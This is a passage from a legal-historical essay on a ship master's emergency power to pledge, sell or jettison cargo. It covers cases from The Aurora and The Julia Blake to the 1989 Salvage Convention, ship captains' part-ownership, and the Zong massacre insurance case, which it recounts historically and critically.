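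The shipwrights finished on 22 July, and Knowlton advertised for a loan of about $7,500 secured on the ship, freight and cargo. The Bank of St Thomas made the only offer, at 14 per cent. At signing, Knowlton produced bills that Lamb & Co. had never seen, and the loan rose to $11,600. Lamb & Co. later complained to Mee that Knowlton was "a disagreeable person" who had spent more than they would have allowed. The ship sold in New York for about $4,500. After the crew's wages and the costs of sale were paid, the ship and freight yielded about $3,500 towards the debt.

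With 14 per cent added, the debt was $13,224. (Waite gave it as $13,324 in the Supreme Court, apparently by mistake.) The bank sought to recover the remaining $9,724 from the rosewood. The wood was worth about $18,000 in New York and would have kept for months in a shed. Ships were always available for hire at St Thomas, and one could have carried the wood on for $1,000 to $1,500.

| | Cargo pledged for repairs | Cargo sent by another ship |
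|---|---|---|
| Value in New York | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Debt left for the cargo to pay | $9,724 | None |
| Cost of the second ship | None | $1,000 to $1,500 |
| Left for the cargo's owners | $8,276 | $16,500 to $17,000 |

So the pledge would have cost the cargo's owners between $8,224 and $8,724, nearly half of what they had. The comparison is slightly unfair to Knowlton, because the owners would have had to pay the ship's lawful charges before taking their wood away. But even after paying the outstanding half of the freight, about $535, and the entire $994 bill for unloading, storing and reloading, they would have kept nearly $15,000. In principle they could have pursued Blake for repairs that benefited only his ship, but the marshal had sold the ship, which was his obvious asset.

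On the same figures, a sensible cargo owner might have accepted a loan of no more than about $4,400. The ship and freight could cover $3,500 of the debt, and avoiding the cost of a second vessel was worth at most $1,500, so the loan plus 14 per cent had to stay below $5,000. Even the $7,500 in the advertisement was far too much. Knowlton could not have known the exact price his ship would fetch, but he knew its condition, and he could have learned with a little inquiry that the repairs would cost far more than the ship was worth.

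A telegram to Rio cost about $5.25 in gold per word, so twenty words would have cost about $105. One to Philadelphia would have been much cheaper.

### Two reasons for the same result

The bank lost its claim to the cargo in three courts, though not always for the same reason. District Judge Choate and then Judge Blatchford, in the Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York, relied mainly on Knowlton's failure to tell the cargo's owners what he meant to do. Blatchford reviewed the English decisions, found their rule "entirely reasonable" and applied it. Under that rule, Knowlton had no authority to pledge the owners' wood without telling them, because he could have reached them.

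The bank's lawyers replied that a shipowner was entitled to repair his ship and finish the voyage, whatever the cargo's owners wanted. A warning would therefore only have let the cargo's owners lend the money themselves and save the 14 per cent, so they should still repay the principal. Choate answered that cargo owners could ordinarily take their goods back at a port of refuge if they paid the full freight and covered the ship's losses. He had no doubt that they could in this case, because the *Julia Blake* had been unfit for sea when it left Rio. A message mattered because it would have given them the chance to make that choice.

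Waite left open whether the English duty to communicate was part of American law, and whether English law, Danish law or the general law of the sea governed a British ship in a Danish port. The Privy Council had looked to the law of the ship's flag in *The Karnak*. Waite held that the pledge failed under any of these laws because the repairs could never have done the cargo's owners nearly as much good as they cost. Owners had to help a ship in distress if they would lose no more by helping than by taking their goods away, but they did not have to sacrifice the goods for the ship alone.

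The two grounds would produce different results in other cases. If Knowlton had telegraphed a full account to the Cunninghams and heard nothing back from Philadelphia, Blatchford's objection would have disappeared. Waite's would have remained, because the repairs would still not have been worth $9,724 to the people paying for them. If the repairs had been cheap and no other ship had been available, but Knowlton had still telegraphed nobody, Blatchford would have refused to enforce the pledge. Waite's opinion doesn't make clear whether he would have done the same.

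The opinion is not entirely clear on this point. Waite also called the notice to Mee "entirely insufficient" and held that Knowlton had needed the consent of either Mee or the Cunninghams before he pledged the wood. The next year Brown wrote that the Supreme Court had substantially adopted the English principles. Waite did not go that far, but his remarks about notice encouraged that reading.

### What the message had to say

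In *The Bonaparte*, the lenders won because the Privy Council accepted a letter with little detail as sufficient notice. The British consul at the Swedish port had written to tell the people due to receive the cargo in Hull that the ship was damaged, but he did not ask for money or mention repairs. No answer came, and a few months later the master pledged the cargo.

Later judges required more. Sir Robert Phillimore, Lushington's successor, took *The Oriental* to mean that news of damage, and even of expensive repairs, was not enough without notice that the master would have to resort to a bottomry bond. The Privy Council agreed with him in *Cassa Marittima*. Blatchford likewise required an explanation of the need to pledge the property as well as the need to spend money.

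The stricter version is easier to defend. A merchant who hears that a ship has lost its masts may reasonably assume that the shipowner will pay for new ones. He has no reason to intervene until he learns that his own goods are at stake. The letter to Mee reported that the *Julia Blake* was dismasted and that its cargo was being unloaded so that repairs could begin. It gave no cost and did not suggest a loan. Blatchford treated the newspaper report the Cunninghams saw in the same way, because nothing in it would have led them to expect that the master would pledge the cargo.

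Waite also thought the choice of post or telegraph mattered. Mee received a letter that had taken nearly six weeks to arrive. He could assume that anyone about to borrow against his property would telegraph, and he had no obligation to answer a slow letter with an expensive cable. A proper warning could therefore look like routine correspondence if the master sent it by post.

The master also had to send the message to the right person. Mee owned some of the logs, but the instructions named the Cunninghams as consignees of everything. Knowlton claimed to have lost the letter containing those instructions, but this did not help him because he could have telegraphed Mee for the Cunninghams' address. Choate also found it hard to believe that Knowlton had forgotten who was to receive his cargo.

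A master did not have to wait indefinitely for a reply. *The Hamburg* required him to get an answer if he reasonably could, "or at least to make the attempt". Brown applied this in 1884 to the damaged rags at Cowes. The shipper was at Libau, three days away by post and within a day by telegraph, and the bark was under repair for several weeks, so the master had a clear duty to ask before selling. Brown thought he had met that duty, although the only evidence was a short statement by a consular officer at Cowes that he and the master had written to the shipper and received no reply.

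A master who got no reply from the owner regained the power to act, but the silence did not count as approval. When Peter Blake had not replied to Knowlton's telegram after two weeks, Lamb & Co. told him the captain had concluded that Blake wanted the usual routine followed. Blake explained in July that he had not known whom to write to and had "never had to do" such a thing before. He then agreed to a bottomry loan, so the mistake did not harm the bank's claim on his ship. But a master who treated silence as consent might have stopped considering whether the loan was good for the owner.

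### A hundred owners at Batavia

By the 1940s the test had become hard for masters to meet. Justice Dixon remarked in the High Court of Australia's *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947) that occasions for using the master's emergency authority "have continually diminished" as communications improved, though the case before him was an exception.

The *Mangola* left Sydney in December 1941 with flour and other goods for Singapore, but the navy diverted it to Batavia, now Jakarta. Singapore fell on 15 February 1942. On the 19th the master went ashore and learned that the port was to be cleared of ships. He asked whether he could send a message to Sydney, and a naval officer told him that the armed services had taken over the lines. Two days later he went to meet a convoy, found no other ships there, and sailed alone for Fremantle, in Western Australia.

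The shipowner then charged the cargo owners for carrying their goods home, arguing that the master had been their agent of necessity. Gillespie Brothers, a flour company, replied that the master had never asked for instructions. The naval officer had apparently been wrong, and Dixon accepted that messages might have got through. He still thought that trying would not have been "a reasonable or even a sensible course". The ship carried goods for more than a hundred shippers, the Japanese were close, and the choices depended on the navy anyway.

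The master's own explanation was better than most of the legal ones. He said there was no time to cable more than a hundred shippers and get their opinions back, and that even with their opinions he could not have picked out each cargo from the ship. If each of a hundred owners independently had a 95 per cent chance of replying in time, the chance of hearing from all of them would be about 0.6 per cent. Any two who did reply might also give opposite orders about the same ship.

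Chief Justice Latham, who dissented on the result, doubted that a master with a hundred principals became "legally paralysed" whenever some of them could be reached. He would have treated the chance to communicate as one element in deciding whether the master acted prudently. Under Dixon's approach, a master still had no authority if he could get the owners' instructions by reasonably practicable means. Both approaches excused the master's failure to communicate on these facts, but they would lead to different results if a master made a wise decision without sending a message that he could easily have sent.

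The shipowner lost for another reason. Most of the judges held that the master had fled to save the ship and everything in it, and had done nothing specifically for the flour that its owners should pay for. The duty to ask also seems to have returned once the ship was safe. The shipowner claimed nothing for the last leg, from Fremantle to Sydney. Dixon explained that the shipowner did not expect to win such a claim because it had not consulted the shippers before leaving Fremantle.

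In an earlier suit by another shipper on the same voyage, Chief Justice Jordan of New South Wales thought that a more diligent master could have obtained instructions. When he heard fuller evidence in the Gillespie case, he called it ludicrous to suggest that the master should have delayed his escape to do so. A master in a burning port could hardly have predicted either opinion.

### Salvors and the fixed power

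A flexible test is hardest on the person dealing with the master. Vollans points out in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* that the other party to an emergency contract usually cannot tell whether the master was able to get instructions, and cannot safely take the master's word for it. Yet the contract might not bind the owner if the master could have got them. Lenders at least had time to ask questions, but salvors, who are rewarded for rescuing ships and cargo in danger, may have to start work within hours.

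In *The Winson* (1982), a ship carrying wheat to India ran onto a reef in the South China Sea. Salvors took some of the wheat to Manila and paid to store it under cover. They could reach its owner, the Food Corporation of India, so the Court of Appeal held that they were not agents of necessity and could not recover the cost. The House of Lords reversed. It held that the salvors had possession of the wheat and a duty to care for it, so the owner had to repay what they reasonably spent on that duty, even though they could reach the owner. Lord Diplock wanted to reserve the term "agent of necessity" for someone who makes a contract between the owner and an outsider. Vollans treats this right to repayment as a more limited doctrine, separate from the full power to bind an owner.

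That decision let the salvors recover their storage bill but left the stricter test in place for contracts. The *Choko Star* ran aground in the Paraná River soon after leaving for Italy with sunflower seeds and soya beans. Its master signed Lloyd's standard salvage agreement on behalf of both the shipowner and the cargo owners. The cargo owners conceded that they would have owed something under general maritime law if he had called in salvors without signing an agreement, but they disputed his authority to bind them to its terms.

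*Salvaging the Law of Agency*, a note on the case in a shipping law journal, explains why the trial judge, Justice Sheen, found for the salvors. He reasoned that anyone who ships goods by sea must expect that the ship may need salvage and that the master will decide when. He concluded that if the master had implied authority to hire salvors for the shipowner on reasonable terms, he must have had the same authority for the cargo owners. Every contract of carriage would then have given the master this power, whether or not anyone could reach the cargo owners.

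The Court of Appeal disagreed in 1990. Cargo owners had not appointed the master, and a contract to carry goods could work without giving him a general power to sign on the owners' behalf. He could bind them only under the old emergency test, which required him to have no reasonably practicable way to get their instructions. (Vollans cites the case as giving masters implied authority to sign for cargo, but that was Sheen's view, which the Court of Appeal rejected.) With telephones and telex, salvors could rarely count on meeting the test.

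Governments had already agreed on a different rule in the International Convention on Salvage, adopted in 1989 and in force since 1996. Article 6(2) gives the master authority to make salvage contracts for the shipowner, and gives both the master and the shipowner authority to make them for the owners of any property on board. Neither has to show that the cargo owners were out of reach, so a salvor can sign with the master and start work.

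This fixed power suits salvage for reasons that do not apply to every emergency. Delay can lose the whole cargo, and a modern ship may carry goods for far more than a hundred owners. The convention also limits how much the master can make them pay. Salvors ordinarily earn a reward only if they save something, the reward cannot exceed the value of what they save, and a court can change an unfair contract signed under the pressure of danger. An owner whom nobody consulted should therefore end up no worse off than if his goods had sunk.

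A bottomry loan had no comparable protection against a bad bargain. If a fixed power to pledge cargo had existed in 1876, Knowlton could have pledged $18,000 of rosewood to raise money for a rotten ship without contacting anyone, and the bank would have had a much better case. He failed the flexible test because it took account of the telegraph office at St Thomas. Vollans argues that the strict test of necessity, more than better communications, is the main obstacle to emergency authority today. The two are hard to separate in the cases about pledged cargo, because Coleridge had made the owner's absence part of the necessity. A rule-maker who removes the duty to ask must therefore protect the owner in some other way, as the salvage convention does by controlling the price.

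## What happened when a master went beyond his powers?

When a master pledged or sold property without authority, the loss usually fell on whoever had dealt with him. In *The Aurora*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that if a master went beyond his limits, his acts became "mere nullities". A bottomry lender lost his claim on the ship, and he could not sue the owners for the debt because the bond had never made them personally liable. He could pursue the master, provided he could find him and the master had assets. But if the owners approved the bargain afterwards, it bound them as if they had authorised it from the start.

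### What a lender had to prove

The lender had to prove that the master had authority to borrow. Sergeant, the lawyer for the *Aurora*'s owners, argued that the bond alone could not prove this, because it was valid only if the master had the power to sign it. Justice Washington took the same view in *Crawford et al. v. The William Penn* (1819), in the federal Circuit Court for New Jersey. The lender had to show by other evidence that he had lent the money, that the ship had needed it and that the master could not have obtained it any other way. Washington also expected an itemised account, so that the court could judge each expense.

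The Calcutta merchants who lent to Captain Smith of the *Aurora* could not meet this standard. Their bond was for 18,000 rupees, of which 10,713 had gone towards the earlier bond from Port Jackson. Story treated them as if they had bought the earlier bond with its faults. The Port Jackson merchants had apparently lent on ordinary credit and asked for security only later. They had also hired the brig for about a year without accounting for the freight, which should have gone towards the debt. Their lawyer argued that they could have had the ship arrested. Story replied that a creditor might threaten an arrest he never meant to carry out, and so get better terms than he had first agreed to.

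That left at most 7,287 rupees for work in Calcutta, though Story put it at a little over 6,000. The merchants had agreed to pay 12,000 rupees of freight in advance, which would easily have covered the work. They trusted Smith so little that they insisted on appointing another captain, yet they handed Smith the whole 12,000. Story thought the argument that they had colluded with him carried considerable weight.

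He was much kinder to an honest lender in *The Fortitude* (1838), in the federal Circuit Court for Massachusetts. The ship was only on its second voyage, but it leaked so badly between Boston and Calcutta that in heavy seas the pumps needed 1,000 to 1,400 strokes a day. The master, Jeremiah Spalding, asked the captains of the three other American ships in port to inspect it. They decided that the weakness was in the bottom of the hull, and a distinguished naval architect agreed. Spalding had the bottom strengthened as they advised and borrowed 11,755 rupees against the ship. The owners later argued that the leak was in the upper works and that Spalding could have stopped it at little expense.

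Story held that an "apparent necessity" was enough if the lender had used reasonable diligence to check it, so he did not need to settle where the leak was. The lender did not have to find the cause of the leak, supervise the shipwrights or make sure that the master spent the money properly. Story presumed that this lender had made inquiries, since the bond mentioned the survey and nobody had proved otherwise. The owners had to prove any claim that the master had other funds or could have borrowed on their credit.

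Story's main argument was that a lender in Calcutta could judge only by what people there could see, and nobody would lend if new evidence in Boston could undo the loan. The owners of damaged ships would then suffer most. He also cited the maxim that if one of two innocent people must bear the loss from a fraud, it should be the one whose trust made the fraud possible. Here that meant the owners, because they had chosen the master.

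This is hard to reconcile with *The Aurora*, where Story had asked for proof that the need actually existed. He evidently saw no conflict, because he quoted the earlier opinion at length. The facts may explain the difference. The Calcutta merchants in *The Aurora* were hardly innocent, because they knew that Smith was unfit to manage the voyage and themselves held the money for repairs.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave a fuller rule in *The Grapeshot* (1869). The bark *Grapeshot* left New York for Constantinople in February 1857. Its master, Joseph Clark, began carrying salt to Rio de Janeiro, perhaps for his own profit, instead of bringing the ship home. In April 1858 he borrowed $9,767.40 there at more than 19 per cent. The tradesmen swore that the repairs and supplies were necessary, and Clark swore that the bark had leaked badly. But members of the crew swore that leaks had done no damage,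 and some said the new copper on the ship's bottom was worse than the copper it replaced.

Chief Justice Chase held creditors to different standards depending on their claim. A tradesman who sued only the owner did not have to prove that the ship needed his goods. If he claimed against the ship, he had to show that it needed them or that he had honestly and reasonably thought so. A bottomry lender had to inquire more carefully, because he and the master agreed on a high rate of interest while the owner was out of reach, in circumstances "favorable to collusion and fraud".

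| What the evidence showed | What the bottomry lender could recover |
|---|---|
| The ship needed the repairs, and the owner did not show that the master had other funds or credit | The loan |
| Nobody proved the need, but the lender had inquired diligently and had good reason to believe in it | The loan |
| The ship needed only some of the items, and the lender had not inquired | The cost of those items |
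| The lender knew that the need was false | Nothing |

There was no evidence that Clark's lenders had made any inquiry, but also none that they knew of a fraud. The Court therefore allowed the bond only for what the ship had needed, and told the lower court to appoint commissioners to work out the amount. This was fairly lenient on careless lenders, who risked only the unnecessary part of the loan. It also stopped owners from getting necessary repairs for nothing. In *The Julia Blake*, the Supreme Court held that someone who lent on cargo had to judge at his own risk whether its owner would have agreed.

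### Surveys, protests and advertisements

A careful master collected papers before he borrowed. He swore a protest, a formal account of the accident, before a notary or consul. He had the ship surveyed, ideally by people a consul had chosen, and then advertised for a loan at the lowest rate of interest.

A survey was the most useful of these because it came from people with nothing to gain. In *The Fortitude*, Story held that a regular survey by competent people, followed by the repairs they recommended, was enough to justify the loan unless the owners could disprove it. The owners' lawyers cross-examined one surveyor with more than 150 written questions and emphasized the discrepancies, which Story attributed to fading memories. He also warned that if courts treated surveyors this way, respectable captains would refuse the work and leave it to "humbler and more willing instruments".

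Clark had no survey. The Supreme Court said that a survey was not indispensable, but that if the repairs were extensive and the need was doubtful, the lack of one was strong evidence that no real need existed. Official approval was not conclusive either. In *The Cognac*, an English case the Court cited, a French commercial tribunal and the British vice-consul had both authorised the bond, but the Admiralty judge still disallowed some of the items.

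The protest was weaker evidence because it was the master's own account. Story refused to hear Spalding's testimony, reasoning that if the lender won, the judgment would also protect Spalding against a suit by the owners. Story later doubted this ruling and hoped the Supreme Court would review it.

An advertisement for a loan showed only that the interest was fair. The single offer Knowlton received for the *Julia Blake* was some evidence of the going rate at St Thomas, but no evidence that the rosewood's owners would gain from the repairs. He also borrowed far more than he had advertised for, so nobody else could bid on the larger sum.

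French law made some of these precautions compulsory. According to a note printed with *The Aurora*, the old ordinance required the mate and pilot to consent to the loan and certify in the ship's journal that it was necessary. The jurist Valin thought these formalities served only to clear the master of blame, so a lender who acted in good faith could collect even if they had been skipped. The later Commercial Code also required the approval of a French consul or, if there was none, a local magistrate. Merchants at Caen had asked for the change, complaining that masters too often put into port on frivolous pretexts and ran up ruinous bills. The owner was probably better protected if an official reviewed the request before the money was spent than if a judge reviewed the accounts years later.

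### Limits that the outsider knew about

An owner could give his master narrower powers than the law did, but the limits affected outsiders only if they knew about them. The *William Penn* was bound for Lisbon during the War of 1812 when the British captured it, took it to Jamaica and later released it. Local ship carpenters repaired it on the security of a bottomry bond so that it could carry American prisoners home. The owner objected that he had not ordered this voyage. Justice Washington rejected the argument because people who dealt with a master abroad could never know his private instructions.

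In *The Woodland* (1874), a case in the federal District Court for the Southern District of New York, the lenders knew what the master's instructions were. The *Woodland*, a British barque, put into St Thomas leaking badly in November 1870. Its owners in New Brunswick wrote to the master, Captain Titus, that he could pay for repairs by drawing drafts (written orders for payment) on them or their New York agents. If that failed, he could use bottomry. The merchants handling the repairs offered the drafts to another firm, J. H. Fechtenburg & Co., and showed it this passage of the letter.

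Fechtenburg did not know the owners' standing and refused to buy the drafts unless Titus made them recoverable against the ship, freight and cargo. Titus did so, and Fechtenburg bought two of them, for $4,606.24 in all, at a discount of 2½ per cent. The owners did not pay, so Fechtenburg claimed the ship.

Judge Blatchford dismissed the claim because the letter allowed drafts or bottomry, and Fechtenburg had insisted on something else. Bottomry might have cost the owners more, but that made no difference, because they "had a right to limit the authority of the master". They also had a sensible reason to prefer bottomry, since the lender would have lost his money if the barque sank. Fechtenburg wanted a debt that the owners would owe even then, with the ship as extra security.

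The ruling seems to give lenders a reason not to read letters of instruction, since the instructions would not have bound the lender, Fechtenburg, if it had never seen them. Fechtenburg might still have lost, because English law had long refused to let a master pledge a ship except by bottomry. But under *The Grapeshot*, a bottomry lender who asked no questions risked losing part of his security.

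### Receipts for goods that were never aboard

The outsider did worse in *Grant v Norway* (1851), an English case. A bill of lading is a receipt for goods on a ship, and its holder can normally claim the goods when the ship arrives, so merchants and banks lent money against these bills. A master signed one for twelve bales of silk that had never been loaded, and people who had lent money against it sued the shipowners.

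The Court of Common Pleas held that the owners were not liable. A master had authority to sign only for goods he had received, and the court thought that everyone in the trade knew this. That was true as far as it went, but knowing the rule did not protect the lender, who could not tell from an office in London whether there was silk in the hold. Story's maxim about two innocent people would have put the loss on the owners, who had appointed the master.

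In 1855 Parliament made a bill of lading conclusive evidence against the person who signed it, but this helped only if that person could pay. In 1916 Congress made carriers liable to good-faith holders. Britain's Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1992 made bills signed by the master, or with the carrier's authority, conclusive evidence against the carrier once a lawful holder had them.

### How an owner could ratify

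Ratification is a principal's later approval of an unauthorised act. The general rules of agency also applied to shipowners and cargo owners.

Only the person for whom the agent claimed to act could ratify the agent's act. When Peter Blake agreed to a bottomry loan on the *Julia Blake*, he could approve the pledge of his own ship but not the pledge of the rosewood, because Knowlton had made that pledge on behalf of other people.

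The owner also had to know the important facts, or knowingly take the risk of not knowing them. Clark's letters kept the *Grapeshot*'s owner, George Law, informed of the ship's movements, but perhaps not of any private trading. By not objecting, Law might therefore have approved the voyages but not any scheme by Clark to use the ship for his own profit.

An owner who ratified a bargain supplied the authority the master had lacked, and he had to supply it for the whole bargain. If a master borrowed 1,000 at 20 per cent without authority, the owner could not accept the 1,000 and refuse to pay the 200 in interest. In *The Grapeshot*, the Court could uphold part of a bond and reject the rest because it was deciding how far Clark's own authority had reached, rather than whether an owner had ratified the bond.

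An owner could ratify what a master had done without saying anything. *The Eliza Lines* (1894), decided by the federal Circuit Court for Massachusetts, concerned a Norwegian bark that arrived at Pensacola, Florida, in July 1889 to load lumber for South America. The master, Hans Andreasen, owned a third of the ship, and the other owners lived in and around Farsund, in Norway. He had no money for ordinary port expenses, so he borrowed £300 on the ship and freight without asking them, although there was a telegraph. Afterwards he told them about the loan and its amount. None of them objected until the ship had run into trouble in a gale and the lender, a bank, was trying to collect.

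Judge Putnam held that the owners had ratified the loan "by their silence". If they had been free to wait, they could have used the bank's money while the bank carried the risk of shipwreck, and still disowned the loan when the ship arrived. He also thought they had impliedly authorised Andreasen to raise the money, because they had known for months that the ship would need it at Pensacola and had sent none. The sum was moderate and the interest fair, and Putnam distinguished the usual cases about asking the owners first, which involved large loans after unforeseen disasters. The decision therefore supports a general rule about silence less strongly than the phrase "by their silence" suggests.

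Andreasen's fellow owners knew that a loan had been made and how much it was for, and people who objected would normally have said so. Peter Blake, by contrast, had only left a telegram unanswered before any loan existed.

Keeping the proceeds could count as approval too. In *Hunter v Parker* (1840), the English Court of Exchequer held that owners who took the money from a master's unauthorised sale of their ship, knowing how the sale had come about, could not then reclaim the ship from the buyer. But keeping a benefit shows approval only if the owner could have refused it. In *Forman v The Liddesdale* (1900), the Privy Council held that an owner who took back his repaired ship and sold it had not ratified extra work that his agent had no authority to order, since he could not realistically have returned the repairs.

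Ratification could also come too late. Under American law, an owner generally had to ratify before the other party withdrew and before circumstances changed so much that it would be unfair to hold that party to the bargain. English judges were more generous in *Bolton Partners v Lambert* (1889), where they let a principal ratify after the other side had tried to withdraw. The rule for marine insurance is more generous still. Under Britain's Marine Insurance Act 1906, an owner can ratify a policy that someone else took out in good faith on the owner's behalf, even after learning of the loss.

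Ratifying an unauthorized act could not take away rights that someone else had already acquired. In *Bird v Brown* (1850), Liverpool merchants acting for a New York seller without his authority told a ship not to deliver his goods to a bankrupt buyer. After the ship arrived, the people administering the buyer's estate demanded the goods. The seller approved the merchants' order only later, and the Court of Exchequer held that he was too late because the right to the goods had already passed to the estate.

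### What the master risked

An unpaid shipwright could sue the master personally as well as the owner, or claim against the ship, as Story noted in *The Fortitude*. The French Commercial Code made a master liable to his owners if he borrowed on bottomry without need or gave a false account of damage, and he could also be prosecuted.

The law required a master to act in an emergency, and Story worried that if an honest master had to pay for every mistake, he might lose everything he owned because experts in another country disagreed with him. Story therefore protected a master who used reasonable diligence and skill and took competent advice, even if a better course had been available. This made surveys useful to the master, whether or not they helped the lender.

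Andreasen fought the bank's claim in court, partly on the ground that he had not asked his fellow owners first. But Judge Putnam pointed out that if the bond had been invalid, Andreasen himself would have owed the money. Norwegian law would have let him recover the other owners' shares from them, but he would still have had to pay his own.

Owners could dismiss a bad master, but this was difficult from another continent. Clark wrote to Law from Constantinople that he could get a paying cargo for New York but had decided to carry salt to Rio instead. He was still in command there more than a year after leaving home.

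### Captains who owned part of the ship

Investors sometimes tried to make a captain more careful by having him buy a share in the ship. *Managing Agency Problems in Early Shareholder Capitalism* (Silverman and Ingram, 2012) tests whether this worked on ships from eighteenth-century Liverpool. Its main data cover 7,079 voyages, about 19 per cent of them under a captain who owned part of the ship. Many of the ships carried enslaved people from Africa to the Americas.

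The study focuses on privateers, private ships licensed to capture enemy merchant vessels in wartime. A merchant captain who surrendered to one could expect decent treatment and a fairly quick return home. If he fought, he might die defending a ship that belonged to other people. Owners could not easily pay him to resist, because they had no reliable way to learn what had happened at sea. Surrender also did not seem to hurt a captain's reputation. William Pearson, for example, lost ships to privateers in two consecutive years and had another command the year after.

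A master who owned a share in the ship had more to lose. The average ship with a part-owning captain had five owners, so an equal share cost about £400. That was roughly what a slave-ship captain could expect in commission on a voyage, and buying the share often took nearly all the money he had to invest.

Silverman and Ingram looked at slave ships that sailed shortly before a war began, or before news of the first captures could have reached Liverpool. Their owners had presumably chosen captains without expecting privateers. Owners who expected an attack might have chosen bolder men or sold them shares, so a simple comparison of wartime captains would have been misleading. Across the outbreaks of four wars, privateers captured 2 of 38 ships with part-owning captains (5 per cent) and 37 of 247 others (15 per cent).

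The difference is large, but it depends on very few ships. If privateers had captured both groups at the same 15 per cent rate, they would have taken about six of the 38 instead of two. The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Among ships that sailed in the year before each declaration of war, the rates were 4 and 6 per cent, and the difference was not significant.

The estimates also became less certain once the researchers allowed for the ship's size, the number of owners, the captain's experience and the particular war. The odds of capture for a part-owner's ship were then about 35 per cent of the odds for other ships. But the standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 8 to 165 per cent, so the data are also compatible with no benefit. The registers add further uncertainty because they did not always record changes of ownership before 1786.

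Another explanation is that bold men were more likely both to buy shares and to fight privateers. Silverman and Ingram could not rule this out directly, but they found that part-owners were cautious in other ways. Their voyages took 28 days longer on average in peacetime and 43 days longer in wartime, though the gap shrank to about 13 days after adjustments. In wartime, part-owners of larger ships left Africa with an average of 108 fewer captives than planned, compared with 53 fewer for other captains. Leaving early meant less time exposed to attack on the coast. This behaviour looks more like protecting an investment than seeking danger.

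Silverman and Ingram (2017) concluded that slave-ship captains who owned part of their vessel were more likely to give up profits from the voyage to keep it safe. The ships' owners also claimed the captives as property, so they benefited from a safe ship but lost money if the sale of captives brought in less. On an ordinary merchant ship, the cargo usually belonged to someone else. A master with a share in the ship would have had more reason to protect it and to pledge other people's goods to pay for its repairs.

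## Could an emergency at sea justify harm to other people?

A master trying to save his ship could destroy other people's goods as well as pledge or sell them. The law allowed this if the need was real, and divided the cost among the owners afterwards. These rules covered only property. In 1783 the owners of a slave ship relied on the rules to claim insurance money for more than a hundred people whom their crew had drowned.

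### Jettison and general average

Jettison means throwing cargo or equipment overboard to save a ship. It is the classic case of general average, the loss-sharing rule that Scott and Story also applied to cargo sold for repairs. Roman lawyers traced the rule to the sea law of Rhodes.

Suppose a ship worth £5,000 is carrying wine worth £2,000, cloth worth £2,000 and iron worth £1,000, each belonging to a different merchant. In a storm the master throws the iron overboard because it is the heaviest, and everything else arrives safely. The loss is £1,000 out of £10,000, so each owner bears 10 per cent of the value he had at risk. (This leaves out freight, which also contributed.)

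| | Value at risk | Share of the loss | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | £5,000 | £500 | Pays £500 |
| Wine | £2,000 | £200 | Pays £200 |
| Cloth | £2,000 | £200 | Pays £200 |
| Iron | £1,000 | £100 | Receives £900 |

The iron's owner bears £100 of the loss himself, since otherwise he alone would lose nothing in the storm. If the ship sinks despite the jettison, nobody owes him anything, because the sacrifice saved nothing.

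This arrangement lets the master quickly throw out whatever is heaviest or nearest, and no merchant has much reason to protect his own crates. Each merchant could sensibly have agreed to the rule before sailing, without knowing whose goods would be thrown out. But the arrangement works because £900 is a fair substitute for most of a load of iron.

### Goods thrown out to save lives

An English court dealt with a simpler emergency in *Mouse's Case* (1608). A ferryman was carrying 47 passengers near Gravesend, on the Thames, when a storm threatened to sink his barge. One passenger threw overboard a casket containing £113 that belonged to another passenger, Mouse, who sued him. Mouse lost after witnesses proved that everyone would have drowned if the heavy things had stayed aboard.

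The judges held that any passenger could throw goods out to save lives, even if the ferryman had caused the danger by overloading the barge. If he had, the owners could recover their losses from him. If the storm alone caused the danger, each owner bore his own loss.

Under general average, the others would have shared Mouse's loss. The judges instead compared the jettison to pulling down a house to stop a fire, and treated saving lives as a public good. A passenger who expected to owe £113 might have hesitated too long. The ruling clearly put lives above goods, and it did not depend on the rescuer having any authority over the barge.

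### The *Zong*

The *Zong* sailed from West Africa for Jamaica in 1781 with about 440 captive Africans aboard. It was a captured Dutch slave ship whose real name was the *Zorg*, according to Michael Cross's review of Siddharth Kara's book *The Zorg*. A Liverpool syndicate, the Gregsons, owned it. *A New Look at the Zong Case of 1783* (Burnard, 2019) describes the captain, Luke Collingwood, as a surgeon who had never commanded a slave ship. He had a small, quarrelsome crew and far more captives than a ship of that size usually carried.

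More than sixty of the captives had already died when the crew mistook Jamaica for part of Hispaniola and sailed past it. On 29 November the ship had about four days' water left and was at least ten days' sail from Jamaica. The crew pushed 54 women and children out of the cabin windows that day, and threw 42 men overboard on 1 December. Later in December they threw out another 26 people, and ten more jumped. Burnard counts these deaths as 132. *A Chain of Murder in the Slave Trade* (Krikler, 2012) gives 133.

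The first mate, James Kelsall, later said that one of the Africans, who spoke English, pleaded with him to let them live and said they would ask for no food or water until the ship reached port. The *Zong* reached Jamaica on 22 December, and its agents sold the 208 people who were left.

The syndicate then claimed £3,660 from its insurers, or £30 for each of the 122 people the crew had thrown overboard. Insurers did not pay for captives who died naturally, so the owners lost the price of any captive who died of thirst. They could recover that money from the insurers if the crew drowned the captive instead and a court accepted that this was necessary.

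Opponents of the slave trade believed that Collingwood had picked out sick people who would have sold for very little. Kelsall swore that all 380 captives alive on 29 November were healthy, but that is hard to believe after so many deaths, and he had taken part in the killings himself. Burnard suspects fraud because of the order of the killings. The crew claimed to fear a revolt by people desperate for water, yet they killed women and children first, who were less dangerous than the men and worth less in a crowded market.

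### What the judges asked

A London jury found for the owners in March 1783. The insurers asked the Court of King's Bench for a new trial, and the court heard their request in May. Most of what historians know about the voyage comes from a record of that hearing. The abolitionist Granville Sharp had someone write the record, according to the educational website Understanding Slavery.

Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, had also presided at the first trial. He told the court that the jury had treated the case as if the crew had thrown horses overboard, "tho' it shocks one very much". The question for the jury was whether there had been "an Absolute Necessity for throwing them overboard to save the rest", as quoted in John Lane's article for the Insurance Museum.

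The printed law report, *Gregson v Gilbert* (1783), summarises the arguments. John Lee, the Solicitor General, appeared for the owners. He said that the law allowed people to be property, whether wisely or not, and that the case was therefore one of jettisoning goods, "of part to save the residue". The voyage had taken eighteen weeks instead of six, and seven of the seventeen crew had died after reaching Jamaica. He argued that these deaths showed the crew had been right to fear a shortage.

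The insurers' lawyers answered that only the most extreme necessity could justify such an act. When the killing began, the ship still had three butts (large casks) of good water and two and a half of sour, so the crew had acted on a fear of running out. They could have stopped for water at Tobago or other islands. Rain then supplied enough for eleven days, but they went on throwing people overboard. The lawyers also argued that the real cause was the captain's incompetence, for which the owners should pay.

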